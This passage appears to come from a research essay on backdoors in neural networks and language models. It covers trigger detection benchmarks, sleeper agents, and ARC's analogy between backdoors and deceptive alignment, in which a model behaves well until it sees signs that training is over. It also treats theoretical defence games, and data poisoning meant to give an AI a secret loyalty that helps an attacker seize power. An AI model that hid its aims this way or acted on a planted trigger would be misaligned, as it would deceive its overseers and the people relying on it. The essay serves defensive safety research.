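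The team then tested tools that generate images to show what a network responds to. The best of these helped people identify the trigger almost half the time, but none worked convincingly on the textures. Tools that highlight the important parts of a given image mostly did badly. Filan pointed out that these tools are an odd choice for finding trojans because they need an image that already contains the trigger.

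A tool's score therefore depends heavily on the kind of trigger that researchers plant. This gives some support to the worry about detectors, but the benchmark didn't compare different ways of inserting the same trigger. Narrow finetuning leaves a constant offset, which is more direct evidence. The offset weakens when developers mix in ordinary text.

A detector that relies on traces of planting can still catch attackers who leave those traces. That reliance is a bigger concern when looking for behaviour that nobody planted. Casper considers the object triggers the most relevant to practical debugging for this reason. His network learned from planted data to associate forks with cicadas, much as a network trained on ordinary photographs learns to associate forks with food.

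### Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment

Triggers can arise by accident, as they did in the model trained on recipes for poisonous fish dishes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that both attacks and "benign failures" in building a model could produce backdoor-like behaviour.

Going from such accidents to a model that hides its aims on purpose is a much larger step. In the online discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, one commenter wrote that attackers could easily create such a hazard by poisoning data, but that it was "harder to argue it would arise naturally". In the same discussion, one of the paper's researchers stressed that many of its results were aimed at deceptive alignment, and that the models' reasoning was consistent with it. This makes the models a closer analogy, but the researchers had trained the reasoning in, so it isn't evidence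 that ordinary training would produce a deceptive model.

Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, develop the comparison in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. They treat a deceptively aligned model as a special kind of backdoored model:

| Backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | A model that behaves well in training and outside it |
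| Backdoored model | A model that behaves well unless it sees signs that training is over |
| Trigger | An input that contains such signs |

In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explains why this possibility is worth studying. Current methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, are good at improving a model's average behaviour on the training prompts, but they give no strong guarantee about its worst behaviour. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and a model misbehaves on one training prompt in a million, the misbehaviour lowers its average reward by at most a millionth, so training creates little pressure to correct it.

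The main difference is that deceptive alignment has no attacker, so Hilton and Xu treat the training process as the adversary. An unrestricted adversary always wins, so they have to restrict it, and they acknowledge that any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

Casper considers deception and trojans more closely related. He defines deception broadly, as bad behaviour that unusual inputs set off and that ordinary testing is unlikely to find, whether or not the model hides it deliberately. By that definition, deception differs from a trojan mostly in practical ways. This view is reasonable for someone who only wants to find the behaviour. Hilton and Xu also care about how the trigger arose, because some defences work only if it arose in a particular way.

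### When a defence can exist

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the analogy into a game. The models are functions that return 0 or 1, which could represent one bit of a language model's output.

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger x*.
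3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on x* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which it is.

The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, which can be easier than deciding in advance whether a model has a backdoor. The trigger must be random. Otherwise, the attacker could choose two equally ordinary functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which one was backdoored.

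The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of possible functions is. The standard measure is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing time, the best chance of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − kdε)

where k stays between two fixed constants. A reliable defence therefore exists if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in d.

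The defender trains a new function on a sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. They repeat this with fresh samples and take the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect function's answer, they flag the input.

Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20 percent chance of including an affected one. If it includes none, the new function was trained only on f's outputs, and the learning method in the proof mispredicts f on at most 0.5 percent of random inputs. With enough votes, the defender wins at least about 98.5 percent of the time. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the attacker's aim or how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

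The strategy fails if the class is too flexible. If its functions can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, the attacker can use only those inputs and flip the label of one. The altered function then looks as ordinary as the original.

The learning method in this proof is far too slow for large problems, but a faster version works for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. For functions about as expressive as neural networks, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient defender does meaningfully better than guessing, even with access to the whole model.

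### Looking at how the answer is computed

For some functions, such as decision trees, the defender can use a simpler method. A decision tree applies yes/no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If two trees give different answers on one input, they also give different answers on every other input that follows the same paths through both trees. A backdoor that affects few inputs therefore requires a long path in at least one of the trees.

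Random inputs rarely follow long paths. If all inputs are equally likely and a tree has 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one input in a million passes through 30 or more questions. So the defender can count the questions each input passes through and flag it if there are too many.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. They think such defences might work better against deceptive alignment than training a replacement model, which could become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. A mechanistic defence might detect the part of the network that infers whether training is over.

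However, checking each component for unusual activity isn't always enough. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor that affects a single input. On random inputs, each possible combination of signals into a component occurs at least an eighth of the time. A defender checking components one by one would therefore see nothing unusual when the trigger appears.

These results support studying mechanisms, but the decision-tree defence uses only the finished function, not information about insertion. The theoretical case for studying insertion is that a developer can observe more than the finished function. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender could easily find even their hidden backdoor if they had the secret the attacker used to build it. Hilton and Xu suggest that records of training might similarly make it feasible to detect deceptive alignment. They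 propose studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

This is the best theoretical argument for the strong claim, but it is incomplete. A single secret fully reveals the hidden backdoor, and ordinary training may have no equivalent. A developer could keep every checkpoint and training example and still not know which to examine.

### From known triggers to unknown ones

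If insertion follows general rules, a developer who knows them can guard against triggers nobody has seen. Credit assignment is the best candidate for such a rule. A name, a system prompt and a white patch each became a trigger because it appeared in the poisoned examples but not in the clean ones. Before training, a developer could check whether the worst examples in a dataset share a feature that the others lack.

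The rules researchers have found so far are rough, though. The regression formula for credit assignment predicts the general shape of the results but often gets the details wrong. The survival of the sleeper agents' backdoors varied with the optimizer. The features that controlled a finetuned backdoor had much less effect on a similar one inserted by weight editing. If insertion is several different processes, a result about one may generalize to the others no better than a trigger-detection method generalizes to new kinds of trigger.

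Casper has a broader doubt about this kind of research. In 2023 he told Filan that deep learning had progressed more through experiment than through theory, and that basic research on how networks work had made no remarkable progress since about 2017. He thought that coming up with a correct explanation of what a network computes was about as hard as getting a computer to write or translate programs, and that checking an explanation was easier.

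He wanted both basic research and practical tools, but thought AI safety researchers had too few of the tools. Most of the research on model diffing and credit assignment came after the interview, so his view of the field's progress is out of date. His point about measuring success still applies. A theory of insertion should let a developer predict or prevent a trigger in a model that the theorists have never seen.

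### Preventing insertion

Prevention matters most when the harm would come before anyone found the trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers what machine-learning research could stop an attacker from poisoning training data to give an advanced AI system a secret loyalty. The system would later help the attacker seize power.

A data filter would have to be extremely thorough, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to insert a backdoor. An attacker who planted 25,000 similar documents would still have 250 left if the filter removed 99 percent of them.

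Developers can also try to change what a model learns from poison that gets through, for example by adding clean examples. But clean examples sometimes create a backdoor where poison alone would have had no effect, and an inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger. These failures are a good reason to study insertion, because a developer who adds data without understanding its effects could make the problem worse. They also mean that developers don't yet have a preventive method they can apply without further testing, which requires some form of detection.

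### Does a defender need to know the attacker's objective?

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what it makes the model do. A good backdoor, in their sense, preserves the model's abilities and reasonable behaviour, so the model passes ordinary audits. If they are right, neither better detectors nor a better theory of insertion would be enough to defend against an attack whose aim is unknown.

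One of their reasons is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. This is true of the model's outputs, almost by definition, but the weights contain the backdoor all the time. Khilar's method ranked trigger tokens highly using only changes in the weights, and Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor flagged most triggered prompts in most of its tests. Neither used a description of the backdoor's behaviour.

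However, both methods compare the suspect model with its original version. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't have the original, which makes their claim more plausible. Even under that assumption, Christiano and colleagues' game provides a theoretical counterexample, since its defender has only the suspect function and never learns the attacker's aim. That defence requires a random trigger and a simple enough class of functions, so it doesn't show that the same is possible for a large language model. A 2026 paper by Li and Kim, which Bouger and colleagues cite, would be a more direct counterexample if its method matches its title and purifies generative models "without prior knowledge or clean reference".

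Hughes and colleagues also argue that a defender who looks for arbitrary backdoors will get many false positives, because the instruction "Respond Spanish:" works much like a trigger. This argument is harder to answer, because an anomaly detector can show that a prompt has an unusual effect, but someone still has to decide whether the effect is harmful.

Filan raised a similar problem with latent adversarial training, which trains a model against internal states that produce bad behaviour. He argued that almost any output is appropriate in some situation, so the training has to distinguish good reasons for an output from bad ones. Casper accepted that the method depends on people recognising failures, but still thought it useful. People cannot check every answer after release, but training could make the model avoid the failures they do recognise.

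But a defender can recognise failure without knowing the attacker's exact objective. Anthropic built its main defection probe from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", which mentions neither code nor vulnerabilities. The probe may have worked only because of how Anthropic inserted the backdoor, but it shows that a defender can sometimes succeed with a broad idea of harm. So the claim is too strong as stated. A defender does need some standard for judging behaviour, and the more specific it is, the fewer harmless behaviours they will have to examine.

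Knowing the attacker's objective doesn't make a trigger easy to find either. When Hughes and colleagues gave a standard search method that objective, it found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Microsoft, by contrast, describes testing for known behaviours as relatively straightforward.

### The case for detection

A theory of how backdoors are inserted helps someone decide whether to use a downloaded model only if it leads to a test they can run on that model. Microsoft's research on open-weight models aims to provide such a test with a scanner that looks for measured properties of backdoors. Probes and activation differences can also provide useful warnings, although nobody fully understands the mechanisms they respond to.

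Research on detection has historical precedent elsewhere in security, but the more important point here is access. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has no training data, because an attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training and an outside auditor may never receive the data at all. Large developers seldom publish their training data, even when they publish the weights. What each defender can do depends on what they have:

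| Defender | What they usually have | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data, checkpoints and weights | Prevention, comparisons between checkpoints, and detection |
| Outside auditor | Final weights and perhaps the original model | Trigger searches, probes and sometimes weight comparisons |
| Customer of an online service | Prompts and answers | Tests of the model's behaviour |

A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it or knowing how it got there. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2022 theoretical result by Goldwasser and colleagues that shows how to do this for backdoors that an attacker activates by slightly altering an input. According to ARC, the defence averages over random changes to the input. It works only if the model's output varies smoothly with the input, which is a serious restriction.

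The evidence supports the weak claim, but whether the strong claim holds depends on the defender and the threat. An auditor checking a downloaded model for a planted backdoor would benefit more from better detection, and a detector that relies on traces of insertion may be good enough. The case for studying insertion is stronger for a developer worried about behaviour that emerges from their own training, since they have the data, can change the training, and cannot count on an attacker's mistakes.

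Researchers could test the strong claim more directly by comparing detectors that use knowledge of how backdoors are inserted with simple probes. They would develop both on backdoors inserted in a few known ways, then try them on backdoors inserted by other methods and on triggers that arose by accident. If the detectors that use knowledge of insertion did no better than the probes on these unfamiliar cases, there would be little reason to think that this knowledge generalizes. A second test could compare changing the training data to prevent backdoors with spending the same effort on finding and removing them afterwards.
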